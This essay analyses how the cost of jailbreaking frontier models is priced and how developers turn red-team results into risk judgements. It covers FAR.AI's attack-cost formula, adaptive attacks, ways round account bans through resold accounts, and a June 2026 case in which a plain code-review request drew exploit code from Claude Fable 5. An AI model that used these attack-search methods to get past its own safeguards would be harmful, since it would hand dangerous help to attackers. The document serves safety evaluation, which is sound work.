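$R$ is 1 if the working combinations share no techniques, and it rises as they overlap. Timm and colleagues argue that ten variations on one idea expose a model less than ten separate ideas do. That seems right for a developer, because one fix might stop all ten variations. It is harder to justify for an attacker who draws combinations at random from this pool, because if ten of 1,000 work, the attacker is equally likely to find one that works whether or not the ten are similar.

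Suppose a test costs ten cents, 20 of 1,000 combinations work, one in ten survives the first check, and $R$ is 1.5. The smart attacker runs 17.5 tests per combination on average, and the price is

$$\$0.10 \times 17.5 \times \frac{1{,}000}{20} \times 1.5 \approx \$131$$

An attacker who runs all 103 tests on every combination would pay about $773 for the same result.

### The saving from a quick check

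The study calls the attacker who skips the quick check "blind". The table compares the two attackers' prices in the four domains where Grok and Gemini had universal jailbreaks.

| Domain | Grok 4.5, smart | Grok 4.5, blind | Gemini 3.1 Pro, smart | Gemini 3.1 Pro, blind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $102 | $719 | $307 | $3,300 |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $838 | $393 | $2,800 |
| Explosives | $164 | $925 | $316 | $1,900 |
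| Hacking | $206 | $954 | $581 | $6,200 |

Timm and colleagues call a safeguard weak if a successful attack on it costs less than $500, moderate from $500 to $5,000, and strong above that. Gemini's hacking safeguards are moderate against the smart attacker and strong against the blind one. The other seven ratings in the table go from weak against the smart attacker to moderate against the blind one. Every rating therefore changes with the assumption about how the attacker tests jailbreaks, even though the models and jailbreaks stay the same.

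The lower prices seem more realistic, even for a novice, because it takes no special skill to give up on an attack that has just failed five times out of eight.

These prices are also averages, and an attacker may be lucky. If the average price is $C$ and the attacker can spend $B$, the chance of success is roughly

$$1-e^{-B/C}$$

Suppose the chemistry company's filter were as hard to break as Gemini's safeguards on chemical weapons, and the graduate had FAR.AI's toolkit. Spending $500 would give the graduate about an 80% chance of success with the quick check and 14% without it.

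### What moves the prices

Timm and colleagues changed the formula's settings one at a time and recalculated each model's median price across the five domains. The quick check had the largest effect. Without it, the median was $925 for Grok and $3,300 for Gemini. A single preliminary test per combination lowered these to $129 and $323, so most of the saving comes from the first test. With 30 preliminary tests, the check itself became expensive enough to raise the medians to $323 and $979.

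Prices also rose roughly in proportion to the number of confirming tests, which the team varied from 21 to 441. Less intuitively, a stricter definition of a universal jailbreak made the models look cheaper to break. When the team raised the cut-off from 60% towards 90%, fewer combinations passed, but each needed fewer tests to confirm, and the second effect was larger. A real attacker who wants a more reliable jailbreak should expect to pay more. Part of the price is therefore the cost of statistical proof, which an attacker may not care about.

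The models ranked in the same order at every setting, with Grok the cheapest to attack, followed by Gemini, and then Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. This is good evidence that the details of the formula don't determine which of Grok and Gemini is easier to break with these techniques. It is weaker evidence about the last two, because they had no universal jailbreaks at any setting and so would have ranked as the most expensive regardless. The analysis also used the same pool of attacks and the same judge throughout, and changing either could affect the results more than anything the team varied.

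The ranking of domains was less stable. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), names hacking as Grok's weakest domain, with an average price of $24, but in the table above it is the most expensive of the four, at $206. The first figure is a simple average, while the second comes from the formula, which allows for near-duplicates and the cost of confirmation. The two measures would give a company opposite answers about which domain to fix first.

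In the study, a jailbreak had to be universal in only one domain to count, and none was universal for biology on Grok 4.5. The study therefore doesn't support the announcement's further claim that $58 is enough for an attack that works across every domain tested.

### What "more than $14,200" means

For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, FAR.AI had to derive a price from a search that found nothing. It used a result called the rule of three. Suppose a share $p$ of all possible combinations are universal jailbreaks. If the draws are independent, the chance that $n$ random combinations include none is $(1-p)^n$. The largest $p$ that leaves at least a 5% chance of finding none satisfies

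$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

With 1,000 combinations, $p$ is at most 0.3% with 95% confidence. The same calculation gave the 0.57% limit for 520 clean attempts on the chemistry filter. A random search would then need at least 334 combinations on average to find a universal jailbreak. To convert this to dollars, Timm and colleagues put 3 in place of $W$ in the formula.

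At a rate of up to 0.3%, a pool of 100 million combinations could still contain almost 300,000 jailbreaks that FAR.AI's search missed.

The limit also applies to the average cost of a search, so it doesn't support the claim in the study's appendix, made with 95% confidence, that any attacker who finds a jailbreak will have to spend at least $14,200. If the average were exactly $14,200, about 63% of attackers would succeed before spending that much, and one in ten would succeed before spending $1,500. Among 1,000 attackers working independently with $500 each, about 35 (3.5%) would succeed.

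The $14,200 figure is hard to reproduce. The study gives the same figure for both the smart and the blind attacker, and for every model and domain without a universal jailbreak. By the formula, it should depend on the quick check and on the cost of a test, which differs between models. If almost every combination fails the quick check, the smart attacker needs about 2,700 tests to try 334 combinations, while the blind attacker needs about 34,400. At ten cents a test, and with no correction for near-duplicates, the limit would be about $270 for the smart attacker and $3,400 for the blind one. To reach $14,200, each test would have to cost $5.31 for the smart attacker or 41 cents for the blind one.

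Ten cents per test is a reasonable guess for Grok and Gemini. The first stage of the random search took 40,000 tests on each model, so the totals of $3,700 and $5,000 imply averages of at most about 9 and 13 cents. Tests on the other two models may well cost more, but that wouldn't explain why the limit is the same for Grok's biology safeguards. Until FAR.AI explains the shared figure, "none found in 1,000 random combinations" is a safer description of these results than any dollar amount.

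The headline difference of more than a hundredfold also mixes two measures, because it compares Grok's simple average of $58 with a limit of $14,200 from the formula. Grok's median price under the formula is $164, and $14,200 is about 87 times that. The difference is still large if the $14,200 is right.

### Attacks that adapt

The prices cover only static attacks. Gleave says that adaptive attacks can be much more powerful, especially when they start from a persuasive static prompt that already works some of the time.

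AI4I's study of Anthropic's models shows how much a purely static test can miss on Claude Fable 5. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), Franco reports that static disguises succeeded in 17 of 46,956 attempts, or 0.04%. An adaptive search that explored several lines of attack at once succeeded on 393 of 7,826 requests, or 5%. Each search sent several prompts, so the two rates don't represent equal effort. Each success covered only a single request, but that may be enough for an attacker who wants one particular answer.

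Franco's results also suggest that a price can go out of date with the next version of a model. The same adaptive search succeeded on 8.8% of requests to the newer Claude Fable 5.1. A single persuasive rewording succeeded on 7.6%, up from 0.4% for Fable 5. AI4I used a different model to write the attacks on Fable 5.1, which may account for some of the increase.

### Labour, tools and accounts

FAR.AI's prices include payments for using the models but not people's time. The search runs automatically, so this omission matters little to someone who already has the toolkit, but it matters much more when people look for a jailbreak by hand. Gleave says his team needs on the order of weeks to find a universal jailbreak in one of the best-defended models. Three 40-hour weeks at $100 an hour would cost $12,000. This figure is close to FAR.AI's limit only by coincidence.

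Other experts have been faster. FAR.AI's search also found no universal jailbreak on the older GPT-5.5, but UK AISI developed one for hacking in six hours, according to The Decoder. At $100 an hour, that work would cost $600. UK AISI's testers, who had extra information, often broke GPT-5.6 within hours too. OpenAI's own automated search used 700,000 processor-hours, which would cost $700,000 at $1 each. These amounts differ so widely because the attackers had different skills, methods and access.

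FAR.AI's study gives the same price for a successful attack on Claude Fable 5 as on GPT-5.6 Sol, but its test couldn't detect a difference between the two models because both withstood every attack in it. Fable 5 has a better record elsewhere. Anthropic reports that government, private and internal teams spent thousands of hours testing its safeguards before launch without finding a universal jailbreak for hacking, though the company expects somebody eventually will.

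The cost of building the toolkit could shrink the relative price differences between models. Suppose an attacker has to spend 160 hours assembling and adapting the techniques, at $100 an hour. The first jailbreak would then cost $16,058 on Grok and $16,278 on Gemini, which is almost the same. Even a model with a search cost of $14,200 would be less than twice as expensive to break as Grok. Timm and colleagues say that for attackers without their tools, the prices show relative difficulty rather than absolute cost. In this example the models stay in the same order, but the hundredfold difference remains only for attackers who get the toolkit free or use it often enough to spread its cost over many jailbreaks.

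The answers an attacker pays for may also be wrong. FAR.AI checked that they were detailed and relevant, but not that they were accurate. Gleave cites research in which jailbreaking a model lowered its accuracy on mathematics questions by up to 92%, and more recent Anthropic work that found almost no loss in newer models. If half of all universal jailbreaks gave useless answers, the price of a useful jailbreak would roughly double.

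The prices also exclude the cost of suspended accounts. Gleave thinks suspensions are currently a weak defence because attackers can buy new accounts from resellers. He suggests requiring a deposit of perhaps $500 for access to the most capable models. Users would lose any of it they hadn't spent when the company banned their account. A single suspension could then cost an attacker more than eight times Grok's average price of $58 and would use up the chemistry graduate's whole budget.

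## From attacker effort to a judgement of risk

Suppose the chemistry company learns that the graduate would need 46 hours to get past its filter. Whether that is long enough depends on how many people like the graduate would try, how long they would keep going, and how much harm they would do if they succeeded. A red team can't measure any of these. Clymer and colleagues propose estimating them and combining the estimates with the red team's results. Their hypothetical developer sets a limit on expected harm per year, such as a number of deaths or a sum of money, and releases its AI assistant only if the harm the assistant would add stays below that limit. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* explains that developers need some link of this kind before they can say which red-team result is good enough for a given level of risk.

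### From harmful requests to a curve

The process starts with a set of harmful requests written by specialists in the threat. The set should cover each stage of an attacker's project, in roughly the proportions a real attacker would need. The people who build the safeguards must not see the set, because they might tune the safeguards to those particular requests. If the real requests are too dangerous to show to testers, the developer can substitute safer ones, but must then show that the safeguards treat both kinds alike.

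Each tester tries to get as many of the requests answered as possible, in any order. A grader scores every answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the same model without safeguards). The developer plots each tester's fulfilled requests against the time they spent. These curves show more than the time to a first success. For example, one tester may get two answers an hour from the start, while another gets none for thirty hours and then a hundred in the next hour, after finding a universal jailbreak.

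Account bans would interrupt the testers, so the developer doesn't enforce them. It tells testers when they would have lost an account and adds the time needed to replace it to their total. A second red team measures how long it takes to get a new account past the company's identity checks. If a tester worked for six hours and would have lost four accounts that each take ten hours to replace, the adjusted time is 46 hours, 40 of them for replacing accounts. The second team can measure replacement time only in part because its members can't break the law, so experts have to estimate how much time a criminal would save by, for instance, buying accounts under stolen names. If each replacement took ten minutes, the total would be less than seven hours.

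The developer also has to account for its daily patches, because a tester with a universal jailbreak could finish the whole set of requests before the next patch. So during the test, the developer also patches after every three fulfilled requests, since experts have judged that a novice couldn't use more than three answers a day.

Finally, the developer combines the curves and extends them beyond the end of the test, which can change the result a great deal. Suppose a tester got 20 answers in 40 hours and a novice would need 180. At the same rate, the novice would take 360 hours, but if the tester's last few answers came from a universal jailbreak, the other 160 might take almost no time. Clymer and colleagues consider this step difficult enough that they recommend testing continuously instead of relying on one long extrapolation.

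### The risk model

The risk model needs the number of attempts per year, $a$, the average damage from a successful one, $D$, and two functions of time. The first, $f(t)$, describes how long different attackers are willing to spend. Clymer and colleagues call it "willingness to pay", although attackers pay in time. The second, $p(t)$, is the chance that someone who spends time $t$ will succeed. The expected damage per year is

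$$R = aD\int_0^\infty p(t)\,f(t)\,dt$$

where the integral is the average chance of success across patient and impatient attackers. The developer calculates $R$ once for a world without the assistant and once for a world with the assistant and its safeguards. The added risk is the difference:

$$U = R_{\text{post}} - R_{\text{none}}$$

The paper's formula for $R_{\text{none}}$ must contain a misprint. It uses $p_{\text{pre}}$, the chance of success with an unguarded assistant, in place of $p_{\text{none}}$, the chance without any assistant. The paper defines $p_{\text{none}}$ just before the formula but never uses it in its equations. As printed, the formula would make the added risk negative for any safeguard that slowed attackers down. The calculations below use $p_{\text{none}}$.

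The red team's result enters through the equation

$$p_{\text{post}}\left(\frac{r}{Q} + E(r)\right) = p_{\text{pre}}\left(\frac{r}{Q}\right)$$

Here $r$ is a number of requests, $Q$ is the number an attacker makes per day, and $E(r)$ is the total time it takes to get $r$ requests past the safeguards. Suppose a novice making one request a day to an unguarded assistant would succeed after 180 requests. If getting those requests past the safeguards takes another 90 days, the project takes nine months instead of six.

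| Input | Meaning | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| $a$ | Attempts per year | Expert judgement |
| $D$ | Damage per success | Expert judgement |
| $f(t)$ | Time attackers are willing to spend | Expert judgement |
| $p_{\text{none}}(t)$ | Chance of success for a given time, without the assistant | Expert judgement |
| $p_{\text{pre}}(t)$ | The same with an unguarded assistant | Expert judgement, informed by tests of the model's abilities |
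| $Q$ | Requests per day | Expert judgement, informed by the same tests |
| $E(r)$ | Time spent evading safeguards | Red-team measurements, with expert judgement about the requests, illegal ways around bans and the extrapolation |

### Three months or six

An invented example shows how much the result can depend on one of these judgements. There are ten attempts a year, and each success does one unit of damage. An attacker needs 12 months to succeed without AI, six with an unguarded model and nine with a guarded one, and anyone who lasts that long succeeds. The time attackers are willing to spend follows an exponential distribution, so if the average is $m$ months, a share $e^{-t/m}$ of them keep going for at least $t$ months. The added risk with safeguards is then

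$$U = 10\left(e^{-9/m} - e^{-12/m}\right)$$

| Average time attackers will spend | Damage per year without AI | With an unguarded model | With a guarded model | Added risk with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.18 | 1.35 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| 6 months | 1.35 | 3.68 | 2.23 | 0.88 |

If the limit is 0.5, the company can release the guarded model when attackers spend three months on average, but not when they spend six. The added risk reaches that limit at an average of about 3.75 months, only roughly three weeks more than the first estimate, and no expert could claim to know would-be attackers' patience that precisely.

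Other inputs can also reverse the verdict. Doubling either the number of attempts or the damage raises the added risk from 0.31 to 0.63. If the safeguards delay attackers by six weeks instead of three months, the added risk rises to 0.64. The red team's measurement therefore matters as much as the experts' guesses, but the company can improve the measurement with more testing.

An average delay isn't enough either. Suppose half the attackers get a working jailbreak from a friend and lose no time, while the other half lose six months. The average delay is still three months, but the added risk is 0.59, which is over the limit. Clymer and colleagues sensibly treat evasion time as a distribution. A developer who used only the average would underestimate the risk in this case.

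Comparisons between versions of a product are less sensitive to uncertain inputs. In the example, the safeguards remove 73% of the risk an unguarded model would add if attackers spend three months on average, and 62% if they spend six. Changing the number of attempts or the damage doesn't affect these percentages. Inputs that are too uncertain to set a pass mark can therefore still help a company judge which of two filters prevents more harm.

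### What the model holds fixed

Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind the risk model. A developer can try to make each one conservative, so that any error would overstate the risk, but this is harder for some than for others.

The model assumes that an assistant affects risk only by changing how long an attack takes, but a helpful assistant might also lead more people to try. Suppose attackers spend three months on average, and the assistant's release raises the number of attempts from ten a year to twenty. The added risk would be 0.81, compared with 0.31 if attempts stayed at ten. Doubling $a$ in the published formula gives only 0.63, because the formula uses the same number of attempts with and without the assistant. A developer worried about this needs to estimate the number of attempts in each case separately.

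Another assumption is that novices send a guarded assistant the same requests, in the same order, as they would send an unguarded one. But a novice might ask only for the few answers that save the most time and look up the rest elsewhere. The safeguards would then cause less delay than the model predicts. When safeguards are very strong, the same assumption can also make the added risk negative, which would imply that releasing the assistant protects people. For example, this would happen if evading the safeguards took eight months, so that the project took 14 months with the assistant and 12 without it. In practice, most attackers would stop using the assistant, and the added risk would be close to zero.

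Novices in the model also make a fixed number of requests per day and gain nothing from making more. This seems reasonable for a laboratory project, where each answer leads to days of work, but less so for hacking, where a program could use thousands of answers a day. Clymer and colleagues accept that their argument is hard to make for any threat where a few requests are enough to cause serious harm.

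The attempts are also spread evenly over the year, although news of a jailbreak could set off many at once. The even spread matters for the developer's plan to correct a dangerous deployment within a month. In one simulation of a universal jailbreak appearing after release, the estimated risk took three months to exceed the limit, so a month seemed short enough. But the simulation left out any extra attackers the jailbreak might attract, and Clymer and colleagues describe the one-month period as arbitrary. They also assumed that a jailbroken assistant is as capable as an unguarded one, which *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) supports for the most capable model it tested.

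### Can caution make up for weak inputs?

Clymer and colleagues call their method "a toy model with highly uncertain parameters", but think an uncertain model is usually more helpful than none, as long as people are cautious about results that depend heavily on its details. Developers can use ranges instead of single numbers, choose conservative values, and keep testing after release.

Ranges help when every plausible value leads to the same decision. In the invented example, the added risk never exceeds 1.05, however patient the attackers are. With a limit of 2, the company could release the model without knowing how patient they are, provided the other inputs were right. With a limit of 0.5, a range of three to six months gives an added risk between 0.31 and 0.88, which doesn't settle whether to release. The range is still useful here, because a single estimate of three months would have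 hidden that uncertainty.

Conservative values are hard to choose because an assumption that seems cautious can lower the estimated risk. In the example, the added risk rises with attackers' average patience up to about ten months, then falls to 0.81 at two years, because very patient people would often succeed without AI. Assuming that attackers are highly capable can also lower the added risk. If they needed only ten months without AI instead of 12, and everything else stayed the same, it would fall from 0.31 to 0.14, because the assistant would save them less time.

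The effects of several cautious choices also multiply. If the company doubles the number of attempts, the damage and the average patience, the added risk rises about elevenfold, from 0.31 to 3.5. Each choice may be defensible alone, but together they could block a product that adds little risk, which is the "crying wolf" problem that Clymer and colleagues warn about.

Continuous testing seems the most useful of these remedies because it can detect important changes in how long the safeguards take to evade. If testers discovered that evasion now took one month instead of three, the estimated added risk would rise from 0.31 to 0.79, and the company would know it had to act. But new tests update only the evasion time, not the estimates of how many attackers there are or how long they persist. If those estimates are wrong, the company could monitor its filter every day and still use a total risk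 figure that is several times too low.

### How far apart the estimates are

Later risk models give some idea of how uncertain these inputs are. Murray and colleagues modelled nine cyberattack scenarios, but human experts estimated AI's effect in only one, a ransomware attack on a small company. Each expert had to give about fifty estimates, each with a range. For the other eight scenarios, the team used a language model that played five different experts.

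When the team compared the two kinds of panel on the ransomware scenario, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. Together, these differences could change the estimated increase in total risk by more than a factor of ten. In *Scalable Delphi* (2026), other language models also agreed well with human experts on probabilities but not on the number of attackers or their attempts.

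In two of the nine scenarios, AI even seemed to reduce the risk. The simulated experts thought that AI tools of the time might slow or mislead some attackers. They also gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the original estimates without AI, and that alone lowered the average, because it removed the small chance of a very large value. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. According to *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), which describes the method behind these scenarios, the ranges cover an expert's uncertainty within the model but not the possibility that the model itself is wrong.

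*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) estimates the risk that an individual or a very small group causes an epidemic with an engineered virus. The model starts with the number of people at various levels of training and multiplies it by the shares who could make a virus, avoid being stopped and want to try. It then multiplies the result by the chance that the virus spreads and the number of deaths. Righetti changed some inputs to represent AI without safeguards that teaches laboratory skills and helps plan an attack. Six subject experts and five superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts) reviewed the model and gave their own estimates. Brackets in the table show 90% ranges.

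| Estimate | Without the stronger AI | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an epidemic per year, Righetti | 0.15% (0.02–1.4%) | 1.05% (0.15–12.75%) |
| The same, median reviewer | 0.1% (0.01–1%) | 0.6% (0.1–3.3%) |
| Deaths per year, Righetti | 2,000 (146–35,000) | 14,000 (1,200–305,000) |
| The same, median reviewer | 2,000 (100–68,000) | 8,000 (550–250,000) |

Righetti's upper estimate of deaths without the stronger AI is about 240 times the lower one. The reviewers' ranges widened from about a factor of ten for the number of people able to make a virus to a hundred for the chance of an epidemic and a thousand for deaths. Some reviewers' ranges for the same input didn't overlap. Their medians were close to Righetti's, but the reviewers had read a draft with those estimates before giving their own, so their agreement is weak confirmation.

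The heavy overlap between the ranges with and without the stronger AI doesn't suggest that AI makes no difference, because the two calculations share many uncertain inputs, and an error in one of these raises or lowers both results. The sevenfold increase in the chance of an epidemic depends mainly on the inputs that Righetti changed. As in the invented example, the relative effect is probably more reliable than the total.

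A limit on expected harm applies to the total, though, and the estimate of that total depends on which average is used. Righetti describes the 2,000 deaths as "expected", but this figure is the median of the simulations. The mean is far higher because a few simulations have enormous death tolls. If the results follow a lognormal distribution, a common choice for quantities like this, a 90% range of 146 to 35,000 implies a mean of about 9,000. A company with a limit of 5,000 deaths a year would judge the risk to be within its limit if it used the median, but not if it used the mean.

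Righetti considers the share of people who would attempt an attack one of the inputs with the weakest evidence. Its effect also depends on attackers' ability. The estimate stays below 10,000 deaths a year if science graduates' laboratory success rate rises to 10%, and below 33,000 if the share willing to attempt an attack rises to one in a million, but it exceeds 100,000 if both rise. Righetti assumed that better AI would double science graduates' willingness, because people are more likely to attempt something they expect to succeed at. The model by Clymer and colleagues omits this effect when it keeps the number of attempts fixed.

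Other researchers have asked experts to estimate the effect of safeguards directly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity. The median expert put the annual chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%. This rose to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make an influenza virus, but fell to 0.4% if developers also kept model weights private and protected their models against jailbreaks, and suppliers of synthetic DNA screened their customers and orders. The experts thought these measures could work, but they estimated the combined effect, so a developer can't use the result to work out how many hours of attacker effort a safeguard has to withstand.

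### Forecasts checked against an experiment

Researchers can test some of these judgements. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the results of a randomised trial run by Active Site, a non-profit. In the trial, 153 novices had eight weeks to complete three laboratory tasks related to building a virus. Some had only the internet, while others also had language models from mid-2025.

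| Group of novices | Median forecast of success | Actual success |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 12% | 6.6% |
| Internet and language models | 27% | 5.2% |

The actual rates correspond to only about five and four people, so the trial could have missed a modest benefit from AI. Even so, 27% was clearly too high. The virologists, who knew the most about the work, gave a median forecast of 40% for the group with language models, while the superforecasters gave 16%. The groups of forecasters were small, but this result is a reason not to choose a panel for its technical knowledge alone.

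In the model by Clymer and colleagues, a trial like this helps estimate the chance of success for a given amount of time. A developer who had relied on the forecasts would have greatly overestimated what those language models added. The trial can't establish what the much stronger models of late 2026 add. Experts can also underestimate AI. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, most participants expected AI to match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025.

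Better evidence about ability still leaves the other inputs uncertain. Before the trial results came out, the middle half of the forecasters' estimates for a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold spread. Afterwards, the median fell only from 0.3% to 0.2%. Parry and colleagues report that the estimates also moved closer together, but participants had seen each other's forecasts as well as the results, so some may have moved towards the group. When the forecasters were asked to imagine a later trial in which AI made novices five times as successful, they only roughly doubled their estimate of the outbreak risk, apparently because they saw laboratory skill as one barrier among several.

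### When a wide range still gives an answer

Cybercrime is common enough for researchers to start from data on actual losses. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) multiply the number of attacks by their chance of success and the damage from each. They start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. They chose the other inputs themselves and say that a mature version should use experts' estimates and measurements of real safeguards.

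With the central estimates, a highly capable hacking model would add less than $1 billion a year in damage only if safeguards cut attackers' effective access to about 1.5% of what a public service would give them. This implies that unrestricted public access would add roughly $67 billion a year. Using the low or high estimate of cybercrime damage instead of the central $500 billion changes that figure to about $13 billion or $133 billion. Public access would exceed the $1 billion limit in all three cases, so the tenfold uncertainty about cybercrime doesn't change the conclusion.

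The conclusion about restricted access is much less certain. Suppose identity checks and monitoring reduced effective access to 3%. The added damage would be about $0.4 billion a year with the low estimate of cybercrime and $2 billion with the central one, so whether the safeguards passed would depend on which estimate the company used. The $1 billion limit is also a judgement. Anterola and colleagues took it from a California law that applies it to a single incident, but their model adds up a year of attacks.

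For biological attacks, they found the evidence too thin to support any numerical limit. For hacking, they also propose a trigger that doesn't depend on the dollar estimates. A developer would have to strengthen its safeguards once its model could sometimes complete all 32 steps of a simulated attack on a company network. Testers could apply this rule without estimating the number of attackers or their patience, but would still need some estimate of both to decide how strong the safeguards should be.

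## Who sets the assumptions and how others can check them

The company that wants to release a model usually also decides who might attack it and how long they would persist. Suppose the chemistry company's filter takes 46 hours to break. It passes if the company assumes that attackers give up after 40 hours, but fails if the company assumes they persist for the hobbyist's 180. There is little evidence for either number, so an honest employee could choose 40 without noticing the influence of the launch date.

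### Who gains from which attacker

Developers also gain from lenient judgements after release. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, argue that companies have an incentive to understate how serious a reported jailbreak is, because they like to advertise that their models withstood outside testing. The companies grade these reports themselves, often by criteria they don't publish. Legal liability is another motive, because a written record of a model's risks could help someone prove negligence in court. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper sent xAI (now SpaceXAI) a universal jailbreak, with evidence that it produced step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. The lack of a fuller response could equally be due to fear of liability or an understaffed safety team.

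A developer can also have reasons to assume a strong attacker. If it expects outsiders to test the model within days of launch, an easy internal test only delays the discovery of weaknesses until after launch.

Outside testers have interests of their own. FAR.AI announced its price comparison in a press release headed *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), although the hundredfold figure compares two different measures of cost. Finding all four models about equally hard to break would have attracted less attention. However, FAR.AI left adaptive attacks out of the comparison, so it didn't simply pick the most damaging attacker, and it published how its prices change with the settings. It also has a reason to stay on good terms with companies it may rank, because it tests models for many developers before release. Testers would also benefit from the independent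 body proposed by Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, and Barton-Cooper, which would grade jailbreaks and pay the people who find them.

### What official guidance asks for

UK AISI recommends that developers evaluate their safeguards in five steps:

1. State what the safeguards have to achieve.
2. List the safeguards.
3. Gather evidence that they are good enough.
4. Plan regular reassessments.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient.

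For the first step, the institute calls it "valuable" to include "the threat actors being considered and any assumptions being made". For the third step, it wants third parties either to gather the evidence or to assess the developer's evidence. At the end, it would like developers to share their reasoning with outsiders for criticism and to publish it, with sensitive parts removed if necessary. The underlying paper, *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*, includes a template of questions for developers to answer.

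The five steps don't specify an attacker, a budget or a pass mark, and the developer makes the final decision. A company could follow all five with the forty-hour graduate in mind, or with a teenager who tries for one afternoon. This flexibility is understandable in guidance meant to cover many kinds of threat. The guidance makes weak assumptions easier to spot but doesn't prevent them.

Developers can use the European Union's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under its safety and security chapter, they are expected to match the realistic abilities of people who might misuse a model. That excludes a token attacker who gives up after three prompts, but the graduate with forty hours and the hobbyist with 180 are both realistic, and a filter that lasts 46 hours would stop only the graduate. Developers also have to judge whether a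 realistic attacker has only today's tools or also those that somebody might release next month. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, wrote a sample safety framework based mainly on this chapter. It combines example wording with placeholders, so each developer still has to fill in the details.

Companies' own safety frameworks often leave similar gaps. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers with published frameworks. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* found that five of the largest developers had expanded theirs, but that these sometimes lacked "quantitative thresholds" and "genuinely independent audits". Without a threshold, a reader can't tell whether 46 hours would count as a pass. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, the same index gave OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind a C+ for risk assessment, a grade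 defined partly by "little external input".

In August, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* that the White House had also completed a voluntary framework for testing advanced models' hacking abilities, which is a different question from how much effort their safeguards withstand. The White House isn't releasing the framework (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #79*), so the public can't check whether it sets any limits on an attacker's skill, time or money.

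### A jailbreak that took almost no effort

A dispute in June 2026 showed what can happen when a developer and a government have no agreed way to judge a jailbreak. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9. Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards, went only to a small group of trusted organisations. On June 12, the US government barred foreign nationals from using either version. Anthropic couldn't verify its users' nationality in real time, so it shut both off for everyone.

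The US government had learned of a report by researchers at Amazon, which sells access to Anthropic's models and also develops its own. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* describes the technique in the report as little more than asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds that the model found a number of vulnerabilities this way and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

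Judged by the attacker's effort alone, this was a severe failure, because an ordinary-sounding request got past safeguards that had withstood thousands of hours of searching for a universal jailbreak. Anthropic instead judged it by what an attacker would gain. It said in its June 12 statement that the vulnerabilities it had seen demonstrated were minor and already known. In its later tests, several less capable models, including GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, also spotted the flaws described in Amazon's report. Every model it tried, even the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit. Anthropic therefore considered the jailbreak narrow and saw no reason to withdraw a product with hundreds of millions of users.

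The government's reasoning is harder to establish. Anthropic says that the order gave no details of the security concern and that officials had supplied only verbal evidence by then. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote after the dispute that the government had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5", but that statement doesn't show how dangerous officials had thought the jailbreak was. Anthropic reports that CAISI, the government's testing centre, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong, but this is the company's summary of a view that favours it.

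Anthropic's comparison with other models is good evidence that the results in Amazon's report would have given attackers little help, but weaker evidence about the technique itself. If the code contained only flaws that less capable models can find, the test couldn't show whether the same request would have uncovered difficult ones. Anthropic says the technique exposed none of Mythos 5's unique abilities. A more convincing test would use the technique on code containing flaws that only Mythos 5 can find, and measure how many Fable 5 identified.

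By June 24, the order faced a court challenge, The Next Web (2026) reported. The government lifted it on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks harmless programming requests more often. The company also promised government testers earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards. In late June, OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 to a small group at the government's request.

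### Scoring the severity of a jailbreak

Anthropic then published a draft of a scale it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to rate jailbreaks that help with hacking. Three of the scale's four criteria directly concern someone's effort.

| Criterion | What raises the score | Effort involved |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The jailbreak takes an attacker further beyond the tools already available | Work and expertise the attacker saves |
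| Breadth | The same technique works for more kinds of target or task | None directly, though the attacker needs fewer new jailbreaks |
| Ease of weaponization | Turning the known technique into a working attack takes less skill and work | The later user's effort |
| Discoverability | The technique is easier to find, or already public | The finder's effort |

Anthropic adds up the four scores to get a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), with each level meant to be several times more serious than the one below. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak gets CJS-0. Reviewers can raise the calculated level if they think it underestimates the danger, but they can't lower it.

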